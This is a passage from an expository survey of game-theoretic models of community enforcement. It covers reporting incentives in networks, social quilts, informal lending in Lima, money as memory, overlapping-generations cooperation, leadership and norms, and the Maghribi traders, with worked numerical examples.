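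The result compares networks only by the cooperation they sustain among neighbours. It leaves out any benefit from dealing with outsiders, such as access to the specialists who make trade between strangers worthwhile.

### Why victims keep quiet

The triangle works because Bob's defection tells Cat that something is wrong. Words could reach her sooner, but Bob may prefer to say nothing.

Suppose that each day a random pair from Ann, Bob and Cat makes a deal, and that the discount factor is δ = 0.9. A deal of size s is worth s to each partner if both are honest, and someone who cheats gets an extra s². A relationship with deals of size s has a future value of 3s to each partner, so two people with nobody else to deal with can trust each other only up to s = 3. Larger deals are possible if cheating also puts a second relationship at risk. Suppose the three agree on s = 3.3.

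Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat trade in pairs, and anyone who cheats is shut out permanently. Ann cheats Bob, and the next day Bob meets Cat. If Bob tells Cat, the two of them can trade only with each other, so their deals shrink to 3 and Bob can expect 12 in total. If he keeps quiet, Cat still trusts him with a deal of 3.3, and he can gain 14.2 by cheating her. Bob therefore does better by hiding what Ann did, so Cat cannot rely on him to report it, and Ann has less reason to be honest.

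Now suppose Ann may return after 19 days, while anyone who cheats during that time is shut out for good. If Bob reports Ann and stays honest, he keeps his deals of 3.3 with Cat and will eventually deal with Ann again. This is worth about 14.7 to him, so he prefers to report her. Ann is still deterred, because cheating is worth less than 23 to her and honesty is worth 23.1. The example leaves out what happens after two people cheat.

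Wolitzky reports two versions of this argument. Lippert and Spagnolo found that people who observe a cheat have no incentive to tell others under permanent contagion, but can have one under temporary contagion. Ali and Miller found in 2016 that temporary ostracism can make people report one another's standing truthfully, whereas permanent ostracism cannot. Forgiveness can therefore make victims willing to share information, just as Ellison's amnesties made them willing to punish.

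News of cheating must also be able to reach others without passing through the cheater. In the star, if Ann cheats Bob and he can talk only to her, she can keep Cat from finding out. Many folk theorems for networks therefore require the network to stay connected when any one person is removed.

### Containing the damage

A threat to cut off a cheat completely may not be credible. If Ann refuses Bob a favour, her other friends may see no reason to stop dealing with her. If they do stop, the quarrel may spread to people who had nothing to do with it.

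Jackson, Rodriguez-Barraquer and Tan analysed both problems in 2012. In their model, people get random opportunities to do favours for their neighbours, and everybody sees whether they do them. Refusing a favour ends that friendship for good. A favour is worth doing only if the person would lose at least m friendships by refusing, where m is at least 2.

Let m be 2, and suppose Ann, Bob and Cat form a triangle. If Ann refuses Bob a favour, their friendship ends. Ann and Bob then each have only Cat left, and one friendship is too few to make either of them do a favour, so those friendships end too. Ann loses two friends without anyone having to punish her against their own interest. If Ann also belongs to a triangle with Dan and Eve, that triangle survives.

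In a ring of four, every friendship also ends after one refusal, so the threat is just as credible. But Dan, who is Ann's friend and a stranger to Bob, loses his friendships too. Jackson and colleagues require that a broken friendship harm only people who were friends of both parties. They prove that a network can meet this requirement and keep its threats credible only if it is a "social quilt," made up of small cliques of equal size.

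In a social quilt, any two friends have at least one friend in common. The researchers checked this prediction against surveys of social networks in Indian villages and found that most pairs of friends did have a friend in common. The finding fits the theory but doesn't confirm it, because people often make friends through friends, which would produce the same pattern without any threat of punishment. The theory also assumes that two people who quarrel can never make up. Ali, Miller and Yang later dropped this assumption and found that far more networks qualify.

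Fearon and Laitin studied how ethnic groups contain conflict with each other. In their account, people know the reputations of members of their own group but cannot tell outsiders apart. When an outsider commits an offence, they can punish his whole group, or they can ignore the offence and rely on his own group, which knows who he is, to punish him. Fearon and Laitin call the second response within-group policing.

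Suppose a town of 1,000 has two groups of equal size, and each person defects by mistake once in 10,000 matches. A mistake between the groups happens about every 20 days. If each mistake starts a ten-day feud, the groups refuse to deal with each other about a third of the time. With within-group policing, one person is punished about every 20 days and trade continues, but each group must punish its own members for harming outsiders.

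If groups can discipline only their own members, a mixed community may find it harder to enforce contributions to something everyone uses. Wolitzky cites Miguel and Gugerty's 2005 study of rural western Kenya, where more ethnically diverse areas had less money for primary schools, worse school buildings and worse-maintained wells. School committee minutes there also recorded fewer sanctions and less verbal pressure on parents who had not paid. Miguel and Gugerty attributed this to the dense ties within each group, but their formal model assumes that sanctions work only within groups rather than deriving this from the network.

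### Borrowing in Lima

Karlan and colleagues (2009) tested a network model on informal loans. In the model, each friendship has a value, which the borrower loses if her failure to repay ends the friendship. Friends she shares with the lender can vouch for her, but only up to a limit.

Suppose Ann wants to borrow from Dan. Her friendship with him is worth 10, her friendship with Bob is worth 50, and Bob's friendship with Dan is worth 20. If Dan lends her 40, she can default, give up the 10, and pay Bob 20 to compensate him for losing Dan's friendship. She keeps Bob's friendship and profits by 10. Dan should therefore lend at most 30, which is 10 for his own friendship with Ann and 20 for the indirect connection through Bob.

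Some rating systems use this calculation to protect against fake accounts. It treats each friendship as a water pipe whose width is the friendship's value, and the narrowest pipe on a route determines how much the route adds. If Ann's friendship with Bob became worth 500, Dan should still lend no more than 30.

The researchers surveyed two shantytown communities in Lima, Peru, with several hundred residents. Respondents named up to ten people they spent the most time with in an average week, and the friends they had borrowed from in the past year. The researchers measured the value of a friendship by the time the two people spent together.

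The results supported two of the model's less obvious predictions. Direct and indirect connections mattered about equally for borrowing, and the weakest link in a route between borrower and lender largely determined how much that route mattered. If people borrowed only from those they liked or knew well, a weak link between a mutual friend and the lender should not matter so much. But time together is an imperfect measure of a friendship's value, since neighbours or workmates may see each other every day without valuing the friendship.

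Ambrus, Möbius and Szeidl apply similar reasoning to insurance, where neighbours share their harvests. Suppose 400 households live on a grid, each friends with its four neighbours, and each friendship is worth one good harvest. In a bad year, only the households in one ten-by-ten block have a harvest. Equal sharing would require the block to give away 75 of its 100 harvests, but it has only 40 friendships with households outside, so it would rather keep the food and lose those friendships. A single household with the only harvest would share it, because it would otherwise lose four friendships. Full insurance therefore fails in such a village, but Ambrus, Möbius and Szeidl show that networks like this one, which resemble those in real villages, can still support a good deal of sharing in less extreme years.

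## Money as a record of past behaviour

In the Lima shantytowns, a lender trusted a borrower partly because they had friends in common. A buyer with cash does not need to share any friends with the seller, even though the notes are useless in themselves.

Kocherlakota (1998), in *The Technological Role of Fiat Money*, uses three people to explain how money records past behaviour. John has apples and wants bananas, Paul wants apples but has no bananas, and George has bananas. Paul buys John's apples, and John uses the money to buy George's bananas. George never saw John give anything to anyone, but the money is evidence that John did. Without the money, the same exchange is a chain of gifts in which John gives Paul apples because George will later give John bananas, and George does so only because John gave first.

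### One token among strangers

Carmona (2000), in *Social Norms and Monetary Trading*, applies this idea to anonymous random matching. In each pair, chance decides who needs help. Helping costs the helper c and is worth u to the other person, with u greater than c. In a single meeting, the potential helper always does better by refusing. The community also has one worthless token and a rule that people help only in exchange for it.

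Suppose Cat needs help and offers Ann the token. Ann pays c now and can buy help the first time she needs it. That will be in the next period with probability 1/2, in the one after with probability 1/4, and so on. The token is therefore worth

u(δ/2 + δ²/4 + …) = δu/(2−δ)

to her today. She accepts it if this is at least c, or equivalently if

δ ≥ 2c/(u+c).

With the parcel-swap values, u = 2 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.67. If u is ten times c, the threshold is 0.18. This calculation leaves out Ann's chance to earn the token later if she turns it down. That chance has no value at the threshold, where a token is worth exactly what she gives up to earn it. Carmona includes the chance and finds the same threshold for any number of players.

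Tokens also solve a problem with simple records, which made a justified refusal look like cheating. Ann gains nothing by helping someone without a token, so she wants to refuse, and refusing doesn't change what she holds. A habitual defector never earns a token, so he can buy help at most once, and only if he started with one. Mistakes don't spread either. If 100 people in a city refuse a token by mistake, the city loses about 100 favours and cooperation then continues as before. In *The devil's dung?*, Ferraciolli, Renzini and colleagues (2025) ran an evolutionary tournament between strategies and found that exchanging help for money is evolutionarily stable and promotes cooperation.

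### A ledger can do what money does

Kocherlakota gave the formal argument in *Money is Memory* (1996). He defines money as an object in fixed supply that nobody wants for its own sake and that has no use in production. Memory means that each person knows the full history of everyone they have dealt with, directly or through others. He proves that any outcome possible with money is also possible with memory.

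The proof replaces the tokens with an imaginary balance for each person. Ann's balance rises by one when she helps and falls by one when she receives help, and people help only those with a positive balance. Everyone then faces the same choices as before, with the same consequences.

The theorem assumes that nobody can commit to future behaviour and that no outside authority enforces promises. The history must also be complete and true, which rules out reviews that a seller can delete. People must not have permanent private traits that their history would reveal. Kocherlakota gives the example of someone with an inherited risk of heart disease. An insurer that could see all her medical purchases might guess the risk and refuse to cover her, but her cash would not reveal it.

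The converse fails in some settings, because a ledger can reward people whom tokens cannot. Carmona's single token would allow only one favour every two periods in the whole town of 1,000, which has 500 meetings per period. Suppose instead that half the people start with a token and nobody can carry two. A meeting then ends in help only if the person in need has a token and the helper does not, which happens a quarter of the time. With a public record, everyone can simply help whoever needs it, and refuse only those who have broken this rule. For u = 2 and c = 1, the arrangements compare as follows:

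| Arrangement | Lowest δ | Meetings that end in help |
|---|---|---|
| One token in the town | 0.67 | 0.1% |
| Half the people start with a token, at most one each | 0.8 | 25% |
| Complete public record | 0.67 | 100% |

In *Money Is Memory*, lecture notes named after Kocherlakota's paper, Dentler (2026) finds a similar gap in a model with three goods, where producing a good costs a fifth of what consuming it is worth. Trade requires a discount factor of at least 0.6 with money and 0.43 with a full record. Dentler notes that part of the gap comes from the model's simplifying assumption that each person can hold only one token.

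*Money versus Memory II* (Araujo and Camargo, 2009) shows that a much shorter record, of what a partner did in the previous period, can sustain full cooperation. As in Takahashi's work, players are indifferent between helping and refusing. Let u = 4, c = 1 and δ = 0.9. If Ann refuses someone, she saves 1. With probability 1/2 she needs help in the next period, and her partner then refuses with probability 0.56, so she expects to lose 0.9 × 1/2 × 0.56 × 4, which is also about 1.

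The record must, however, show whether Ann had the opportunity to help. If it lists only the help she gave, nobody can tell whether she refused someone or was never asked. Araujo and Camargo prove that such a record cannot sustain help in every meeting where somebody needs it. Money can sometimes do better. In their example, people in the last period of their lives give a token to any partner who has done everything asked of him, even if he was asked for nothing, so people who had no chance to help can also show that they did not refuse. Araujo and Camargo also cite a later result of Kocherlakota's, in which the digits of a perfectly divisible money balance encode a person's entire history, though no actual currency works that way.

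### Do strangers need money at all?

Economists call money essential if it makes possible outcomes that people could not otherwise achieve. Models of money usually had infinitely many people, which made it easy to show that money is essential, because contagion cannot deter anyone in an infinite population. In a finite population, contagion can deter people from refusing to help, and help then takes place in every meeting, including those where the person in need has no token.

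Contagion is slower in the helping game than in the prisoner's dilemma, because people reveal that they have stopped cooperating only when someone asks them for help. The number of defectors initially grows by half each period instead of doubling. With u = 2 and c = 1, contagion deters a first refusal if δ is at least about 0.96 in the town of 1,000 and 0.98 in a city of a million. Carmona proves that the threshold approaches 1 as the population grows. With tokens, the threshold stays at 0.8, and it is lower if fewer people hold tokens.

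Araujo (2004), in *Social norms and money*, also concludes that a norm of giving can replace money if the population is finite and people are patient enough. For a given discount factor δ, however, the norm breaks down once the population grows large enough, and greater specialisation can also undermine it. Money is therefore most useful in large populations of moderately patient people. Very patient people could in theory do better with gifts, but in the laboratory Duffy and Puzzello (2013) found that subjects chose money even when some gift-giving equilibria would have given them higher payoffs.

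In *Contagion Equilibria in a Monetary Model*, Aliprantis, Camera and Puzzello (2007) challenged the idea that large populations need money. They studied an influential model by Ricardo Lagos and Randall Wright in which people alternate between meeting anonymously in pairs and trading together in a central market. Many economists had thought that anonymity and random pairing were enough to make money essential in this model.

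Suppose each pairwise round is the helping game with u = 2 and c = 1. In the market round that follows, everyone supplies goods that cost 1 to make and receives goods worth 2. If Ann refuses to help Bob, he supplies nothing in the next market. Everyone sees that somebody has supplied nothing, and all trade ends. Ann saves 1 by refusing Bob and another 1 by also supplying nothing in that market, but she loses all later trade, which was worth 1.5 per period. She therefore helps Bob if 2 ≤ 1.5δ/(1−δ), or δ ≥ 0.57. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the population, because everyone sees at the first market that somebody has supplied nothing.

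Aliprantis and colleagues concluded that patient people in this model could do better without money. Their result requires everyone to see individual behaviour in the market without error. They acknowledge that a little noise would undo it, just as honest mistakes made a single public signal useless in a group of 1,000.

Lagos and Wright (2007) responded with a comment, *When is Money Essential?* Araujo and Camargo argue that in the original model's central market, nobody can see what any one trader does and no trader is large enough to move prices. Without money, such a market doesn't help people enforce more cooperation than they could in pairs. Araujo, Camargo and colleagues (2012), in *The essentiality of money in environments with centralized trade*, show that whether money is essential depends on how one models trade in the market. For example, if one of 1,000 equal sellers withdraws,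 supply falls by 0.1% and the price rises slightly. If nothing else ever moves the price, everyone can infer that somebody has defected, even without seeing names or individual actions. So for money to be essential, people must be unable to detect that someone has stopped cooperating, as well as unable to recognise each other.

Most real economies have both money and partial records. *Optimal Allocations With Incomplete Record-Keeping and No Commitment* (Kocherlakota and Wallace, 1996) studies money alongside a public record that is updated after a delay. *Limited memory and the essentiality of money* (Araujo and Camargo) considers a large finite population in which only a fraction of people have public histories. It shows that, however small that fraction, a social norm achieves the best possible outcome for any population size, so even a partial record can make money unnecessary.

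### Empty purses and full ones

A person who has never refused anybody can still run out of tokens. If the town issues one token per person and people may carry any number, then after many rounds of chance meetings some people hold several and about half hold none, so about half of all requests fail. With three tokens per person, about a quarter fail.

Issuing more tokens eventually does harm, because people who have plenty don't need to earn more. Let u = 2, c = 1 and δ = 0.99, and suppose Ann already holds 34 tokens. She would spend a 35th only on the 35th occasion she needed help. Waiting for each occasion multiplies the token's value by δ/(2−δ), or about 0.98, so the 35th token is worth at most 2 × 0.98³⁵, or about 0.99, to her now. Since helping costs 1, she refuses. If everyone in the town started with 34 tokens, nobody would ever help.

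Hoarding tokens leaves others without any. In Carmona's model, a token holder who needs help is always better off spending the token. But if the holder lost the town's only token, or refused to spend it, all help would stop.

A token also carries little information about its holder. Ann may have earned it, inherited it or stolen it, and she may have turned away a hundred people who had none. Carmona assumes that the help and the token change hands together once both sides agree. In many purchases, however, buyers discover the quality only after paying, so a seller of bad coats collects the same tokens as an honest one. The community still needs ratings or gossip to keep sellers honest.

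### Tokens as evidence in a network

Tokens can also help where one person can block gossip, as Ann could at the centre of the star network. Wolitzky (2015), in *Communication with tokens in repeated games on networks*, studies when people can cooperate as well as they could if everyone saw everything. With talk alone, this is guaranteed to be possible only when nobody can block gossip.

Wolitzky's main result is that tokens remove this restriction. They are interchangeable, and neighbours can pass them freely to one another. Suppose Bob gives Ann a token after each honest deal, and Cat deals with Ann only if Ann hands her one. Ann can lie about how she treated Bob, but she cannot hand over a token she does not have. This simple version works only if Ann cannot stockpile tokens. Wolitzky also gives conditions under which tokens let players achieve more than conversation alone, and notes the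 resemblance to some models of money.

### Public ledgers

Digital ledgers have made Kocherlakota's comparison practical. Dentler describes a blockchain, a transaction record that its users maintain together without a central record-keeper, as a partial version of the perfect history in the theorem. It shows who paid whom but can't enforce promises. Dentler's example is the stablecoin, a digital token whose issuer promises to exchange it for ordinary currency. Even if the ledger is accurate, the issuer can break that promise by disappearing with the reserves, so Dentler argues that regulation has to enforce it.

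*Privacy is Fungibility* (2026) raises a different objection, based on *Money is Privacy*, an earlier paper by Kahn and colleagues. In one of their models, consumers can either pay with money or buy on credit and reveal who they are. If theft is too likely and too damaging, they trade only with money. Kahn and colleagues treat perfect memory as dangerous because outsiders can exploit it, and *Privacy is Fungibility* identifies the same danger in a public blockchain, whose history anyone can read. Kocherlakota's theorem does not cover this case, since no outsiders in his model can use the record to rob people.

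## Overlapping generations

In an overlapping-generations model, people live for limited spans, and old and young always coexist. Paul Samuelson introduced the idea to economics in a 1958 paper, in which money lets the old buy help from people too young to owe them anything. A norm can do the same job without money, even though people who know they are in their last year lose nothing by cheating. If a whole group grows old together, cooperation unravels, as it does between any two players who know which round is their last. Some models of records avoid this by letting people leave at random. In overlapping-generations models, people know when they will leave, and cooperation can survive because they leave at different times.

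### A gift from young to old

Suppose everyone lives for two periods. A young person can pay 1 for a gift that an old person values at 3. The old can give nothing back, and the young give only to old people who gave when young. If Ann gives, she pays 1 now and receives 3 in old age, worth 3δ to her today. She therefore gives if δ is at least 1/3. At δ = 0.9, giving leaves her 1.7 better off.

Bob rewards Ann, although she has never given him anything. He helps her because he wants help from Cat, who is not yet born. The arrangement works only if there is no known last generation, since a generation with no successors would keep its money.

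The rule has a flaw, however. Suppose Ann refuses to give. Bob is now supposed to refuse Ann, but Cat will ask only whether Bob gave. Refusing would save him 1 and cost him 2.7, so he gives, and Ann goes unpunished. A label that records only someone's last action fails for the same reason. Offerman, Potters and Verbon (1998), in *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment*, discuss two rules that avoid the problem:

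- **Grim trigger.** After one refusal, nobody ever gives again. Bob refuses Ann because Cat will refuse him whatever he does.
- **Defector-detector.** A young person gives unless an odd number of people in a row have just refused. After Ann's refusal, Bob refuses her. Cat then sees two refusals in a row and helps Bob. She would also have helped him if he had given to Ann, so he keeps his 1.

Under the first rule, one selfish person can end the gifts for good. The second rule confines the damage to that person, but it works only if Cat knows why Bob refused.

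The economist Peter Hammond analysed a chain of this kind in 1975 as a "pension game". He showed that trigger strategies can support an efficient pension scheme in which each generation pays for the one before. He also thought it reasonable to expect players to settle on this outcome because they would see it was in their interest, but nobody tested this until much later.

### Teams that let the oldest slack

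*Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (Cremer 1986) uses the chain to explain why organizations that outlive their members get more work out of them. Nothing can make people work in their last period, so the organization does not require it and uses that easy period as a reward for earlier work.

For example, a team of five might have one person join and the oldest retire each year. Working costs a member 1 and adds 3 to the team's income, which all five share equally. A worker gets back only 0.6 of the 3, so no one would work without a further incentive. Under the team's norm, members work for four years and slack in the fifth, which gives each member a share of 2.4 a year. If anyone shirks before their fifth year, all work stops from the next year.

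| Year of service | Payoff this year | Payoff still to come | Gain from shirking now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 6.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 5.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 (may slack) | 2.4 | 0 | – |

Everybody in the first four years of a career has far more to lose than to gain by shirking. The threat is also credible, because nobody wants to work alone. A career is worth 8, compared with 10 if the oldest could be made to work and 0 if nobody worked.

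Newcomers are willing to do the hardest work because they have the most future payoff to lose. Suppose that each year somebody must do an unpleasant job that lowers that person's payoff by 5, on top of the ordinary work. Refusing all work would save that person 5.4. Only the newcomer, who has 6.6 in future payoff to lose, would rather do the job. This fits Cremer's finding that it can be optimal to give the youngest workers the most arduous tasks.

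Dickson and Shepsle, in *Working and Shirking*, compare norms that excuse only senior members from work with "dependency" norms, which also excuse the young. They prove that, without discounting, for every dependency equilibrium there is a seniority equilibrium that people would prefer before joining. In the team of five, each extra year of work adds 2 to the value of a career, and excusing newcomers gives up the effort that is easiest to enforce.

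Current members may disagree about when slacking should begin. If work added only 1.5 to the team's income, a career would be worth 2 under the existing norm and 1.5 if fourth-year members could slack too. But a member already in the fourth year would get 1.8 from the remaining two years under the laxer norm and 1.4 under the existing one. Dickson and Shepsle therefore also ask which norm a majority would vote for.

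### How long lives must be

The same device works in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two people share an office, with g = ℓ = 1 and no discounting. Each serves 2T periods, the first T with an older partner and the last T with a younger one. Both cooperate in every period except the older partner's last, when the older partner defects and the younger one still cooperates.

The older partner earns 2 by cheating in that last period. Cheating one period earlier would earn 2 and then nothing, instead of 1 and then 2, so the older partner waits. The younger partner loses 1 in the older partner's last period but earns the same 2 T periods later. Refusing to accept that loss would save 1 but, if the next partner hears about it, forfeit a second half of the career worth T+1.

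A career therefore yields a total of 2T−1, or an average of 1 − 1/(2T) per period. The average is 0.9 when partners overlap for five periods and 0.99 when they overlap for 50. The overlap must be long enough to fit a bonus that outweighs any temptation, and the career long enough that the bonus barely affects the average.

Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved a folk theorem: players can come close to any mutually beneficial outcome if both life spans and overlaps are long enough. David Salant had studied games with overlapping generations the year before, and Smith (1992), in *Folk theorems in overlapping generations games*, gave another version of the theorem.

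Smith made the usual assumption that players' payoffs can vary independently, but Kandori did not need it. Staggered retirement makes it possible to reward Bob for punishing Ann without also rewarding her, because his good years can come after she has left.

### What newcomers know

Now suppose a new partner in the shared office cannot learn what happened before. A younger partner who cheats the retiring one loses nothing, so nobody pays the retirement bonus. Each pair then plays an ordinary game with a known last round and defects throughout.

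Partial knowledge may be no better. Suppose each young person in the gift example can see the choices of the last ten generations, and the oldest choice Cat can see is Zoe's. Dan, who comes after Cat, cannot see Zoe's choice, so his treatment of Cat cannot depend on it. The gift costs Cat 1 whatever Zoe did, so unless Cat is exactly indifferent between giving and refusing, she has no reason to respond to Zoe's choice. The same is true for every generation, so only the last nine choices matter. The same argument then rules out the ninth, and so on until nobody responds to any past choice. Refusing to give then has no consequences, so nobody gives.

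In *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, Bhaskar (1998) proved that even mild limits on what people know about the past rule out gifts in pure-strategy equilibria, where nobody chooses at random. His later work with Thomas on lenders with short memories uses a similar unravelling argument. In *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability*, Yoon (2001) found that cooperation fails in some classes of games if newcomers see only recent history.

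The young can sustain giving again by sometimes choosing at random. Let δ = 0.9, and suppose each young person sees only whether the old person gave. The young always help those who gave and help those who refused about 63% of the time. Giving then raises Bob's chance of help by about 37 percentage points, which is worth 0.37 × 2.7 ≈ 1, the same as the cost of giving. He is therefore indifferent between giving and refusing, so he is willing to choose at random. Bhaskar uses this kind of randomization to recover a version of the folk theorem with very little information.

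This equilibrium is as fragile as the one in Takahashi's model of scores. Suppose the cost of a gift varies slightly from person to person, and each person knows only their own. Whatever Bob did, Cat prefers to help him if her cost is 0.99 and to refuse him if it is 1.01. Bob's conduct no longer affects his chances of receiving a gift, so he keeps his money. Bhaskar proved that with small random differences of this kind, the only equilibrium is one without gifts.

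Newcomers can also learn about the past by asking their predecessors. In *Organizations and overlapping generations games* (Lagunoff and Matsui, 2004), each member of an organization replaces a predecessor who had the same preferences and the same choices to make. A new member saw nothing that happened before arriving and relies on the predecessor's account, which nobody can check.

Lagunoff and Matsui also consider altruism towards successors, which could make such messages more or less reliable. Suppose Bob is retiring and Ben will replace him. If Bob doesn't care about Ben, he has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth. If he does care, and another firm is about to retaliate for something Bob did, he will warn Ben. But if the truth would commit Ben to punishing somebody else in a way that also hurts Ben, Bob might lie and say that all is well.

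Even people who care about their successors as much as about themselves can end up with very bad outcomes. *A “Super” Folk Theorem for Dynastic Repeated Games* (Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, 2006) gives each short-lived player the preferences of someone who lives forever. The theorem is "super" because it includes outcomes worse than an infinitely lived player would ever have to accept. In *Social Memory Evidence and Conflict*, also by Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, false beliefs about the past can lead each generation to repeat its predecessors' mistakes, with all-out wars that recur arbitrarily often. Less accurate information about current decisions can prevent this, because it stops social memory from being systematically wrong.

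### Chains in the laboratory

Offerman and colleagues tested Hammond's pension game on 77 students at Tilburg University. Each student in a chain chose once whether to cooperate, after seeing every earlier choice. After each choice, the chain had a 10% chance of ending. A student earned 50 guilders if both she and her successor cooperated, 70 if only her successor did, 15 if only she did, and 30 if neither did. In the report's units, g is 1 and ℓ is 0.75.

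In the basic version, only 5 of 31 choices were cooperative, and no cooperative choice was followed by another. Cooperators earned 15 guilders each and defectors about 37. The students also wrote down complete strategies, and 28 of 39 planned to defect whatever had happened before. Only two devised anything like a trigger strategy on their own, which is hard to reconcile with Hammond's expectation.

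Other students received a recommendation, credited to an earlier participant, to cooperate as long as everyone before them had cooperated. Cooperation rose to 11 of 30 choices. With four chains in each version, the difference was only marginally significant. About half of these students wrote some kind of trigger strategy, but 42% still planned to defect unconditionally.

Offerman and colleagues then had a computer arrange the written strategies in random chains, a million times over:

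| Strategies | Cooperative choices |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | about 18% throughout |
| Grim trigger recommended | 37% at first, falling to 7% |
| Tit-for-tat in place of grim trigger | falling to 9% |
| Defector-detector in place of grim trigger | 23% on average |

The recommendation made more people willing to cooperate but lowered cooperation in the simulated chains, because each unconditional defector caused every later player using the grim trigger to defect. The last two rows assume that students would have followed the gentler rules as readily as the grim one. Even under the defector-detector rule, someone who always defected earned at least as much as someone who followed the rule, and with less risk.

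The students had no chance to learn from repetition, but people usually go through old age only once too. *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (2018) tests the effect of overlap by comparing organizations that replace one of two members at a time with organizations that replace both at once. Newcomers who joined a remaining member responded to the organization's history, as the theory predicts, but this was not enough to raise cooperation substantially. The experiment gave "at best weak support" to the idea that overlap helps.

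### Leaders and drift

One act that every later generation remembers may do more for a norm than many acts that only the next generation sees, if unforgiving rules and short memories both undermine cooperation. Acemoglu and Jackson (2015), in *History, Expectations, and Leadership in the Evolution of Social Norms*, study this in a chain where each person chooses once and deals with one older and one younger person. Both sides gain from mutual cooperation, and a person who cooperates alone loses, but nobody gains by cheating a cooperator. People therefore need confidence in their neighbours more than a threat of punishment.

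A few people always cooperate or always refuse, whatever the payoffs. Everyone else sees a noisy signal of what the older person did and has to guess what the younger one will do. Occasionally someone is prominent, meaning that all later generations see exactly what that person did.

Suppose a player gains 3 from mutual cooperation and loses 7 from cooperating alone, so that cooperating is worthwhile only if the neighbours cooperate with an average probability of at least 70%. Suppose also that 5% of people always cooperate, 5% always refuse, and both neighbours matter equally. Finally, assume that the worst possible signal is nine times as likely after a refusal as after cooperation, and the best nine times as likely after cooperation as after a refusal.

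After a prominent person has cooperated and ordinary people have followed, each sees a 95% chance that the older neighbour cooperated. The worst signal lowers this to 68%. The younger neighbour has a 95% chance of cooperating, so the average is 81% and cooperation continues whatever the signals. After a prominent refusal, the starting belief is 5%, and the best signal raises it only to 32%. Even if the younger neighbour were 95% likely to cooperate, the average would be 64%, which is too low for ordinary people to cooperate. The same society can therefore keep cooperating or keep refusing, depending on the last act that everybody remembers.

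A prominent person can break out of distrust if cooperation is a little less risky. If mutual cooperation gains 4 and cooperating alone loses 6, the required average falls to 60%. An ordinary person with the best signal still refuses, because the next generation would probably dismiss any sign of cooperation as noise. A prominent person with the same signal knows that the next generation will see the act and follow it, so the average is 64% and cooperating is the better choice.

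The next generation would also be less willing to follow if later generations did not see the act, because it could not count on them to respond. Acemoglu and Jackson show that someone whose act everybody sees needs a less favourable signal to start cooperating than someone whose act only the next generation sees clearly.

When cooperation is riskier, a prominent cooperator's influence fades over time. The first person after the prominent cooperator knows that their older neighbour cooperated. The second knows that the first may be someone who always refuses, and so reacts to a bad signal about the first's action. The third must also consider that the second may have refused because of a bad signal. Each generation is more suspicious than the last, and cooperation declines towards a steady level until another prominent act. After a prominent refusal, in the corresponding range of payoffs,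 cooperation recovers in the same gradual way.

In a prisoner's dilemma, where a player gains by cheating a cooperator, Acemoglu and Jackson find that cooperation can still survive if signals are precise enough and people care enough about their dealings with the next generation. People then cooperate only after good signals, since no equilibrium has them cooperate regardless of the signal.

Their main example is Nelson Mandela, who wore the jersey of South Africa's mostly white rugby team, long a symbol of apartheid, when he presented the team with the 1995 World Cup. They also cite George Washington's refusal to seek a third term. Both cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because we can't observe what would have happened otherwise. In *The power of leadership in changing social norms*, Galeotti, Krutaj and Villeval (2026) find that leaders appointed by the experimenters were highly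 effective at moving groups with differing preferences to a more efficient norm. How soon the norm changed depended on whether the leaders followed their own preferences or the majority's, and communication among group members encouraged leaders to follow the majority.

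## Medieval merchants: the Maghribi traders and the Law Merchant

Two groups of medieval merchants are famous examples of community enforcement. In the eleventh century, the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Muslim Mediterranean, entrusted goods to agents hundreds of miles away. In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, merchants from Flanders, Italy and elsewhere met at the fairs of Champagne, in north-eastern France, where judges settled their disputes. Economists have modelled how both groups kept their members honest, but historians have questioned whether either group worked that way.

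### Goods in an agent's hands

A merchant in Fustat, now part of Cairo, could sail to Sicily with his goods or send them to an agent there. The agent unloaded the ship, paid the customs and bribes, stored the goods and decided when, to whom and at what price to sell them. Hiring an agent spared the merchant a dangerous voyage, but the agent could steal the goods or report a lower price than he had received.

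In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, Greif (1989) argued that the traders solved this problem by acting as a "coalition". Members hired only other members, and none would hire an agent who had cheated any of them. His evidence came from the Cairo Geniza, a store of old papers in a Fustat synagogue, where people left documents in case they contained the name of God. The historian Moshe Gil published 818 documents concerning known traders. Most are letters between merchants and agents, and the rest include 55 accounts and 26 court documents. In one letter, an agent explains that he acted as he did so that nobody could accuse him of exceeding his orders.

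Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, modeled the argument as a game. Harbord (2006), in *Enforcing Cooperation Among Medieval Merchants*, gives a compact version, simplified further here by assuming that an agent without work earns nothing.

An honest agent earns a wage W each period. An agent who cheats gains a payoff a and loses his job. An honest agent can also lose his job, for example when a business closes, and this happens with probability τ per period. While out of work, he finds a new job with probability h per period. If a job is worth V to him, being out of work with a clean record is worth rV, where r = h/(1−δ(1−h)).

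If nobody hires a cheat, an agent who cheats gets a and nothing afterwards, so he stays honest if V is at least a. Since V = W + δ(1−τ)V + δτrV, the lowest wage that keeps him honest is

W = a[1 − δ + δτ(1−r)].

Let a = 10, δ = 0.9, τ = 0.2 and h = 0.8. Then r is about 0.98 and the wage is about 1.04. If only the victim punishes, and other merchants hire the cheat as readily as anyone else, cheating is worth a + δrV and the wage has to be 1/(1−δr) times as high, or about 8.6. A merchant who earns 12 with an agent, before paying him, and 5 without one will pay at most 7. He can therefore use an agent if the whole group punishes cheats, but not if only victims do.

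Merchants also have a selfish reason to avoid a known cheat. If he loses his post through no fault of his own, nobody else will hire him, so r is 0 for him and his job is worth less at any given wage. A merchant must pay him 2.8 to keep him honest, compared with 1.04 for an agent with a clean record. An outsider whom no other member would hire must also be paid 2.8, so members have a reason to hire one another. The wages differ only because honest agents sometimes lose their posts. If τ were 0, both wages would be 1 and merchants would have no reason to care about an agent's past.

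### Why dismiss the cheat?

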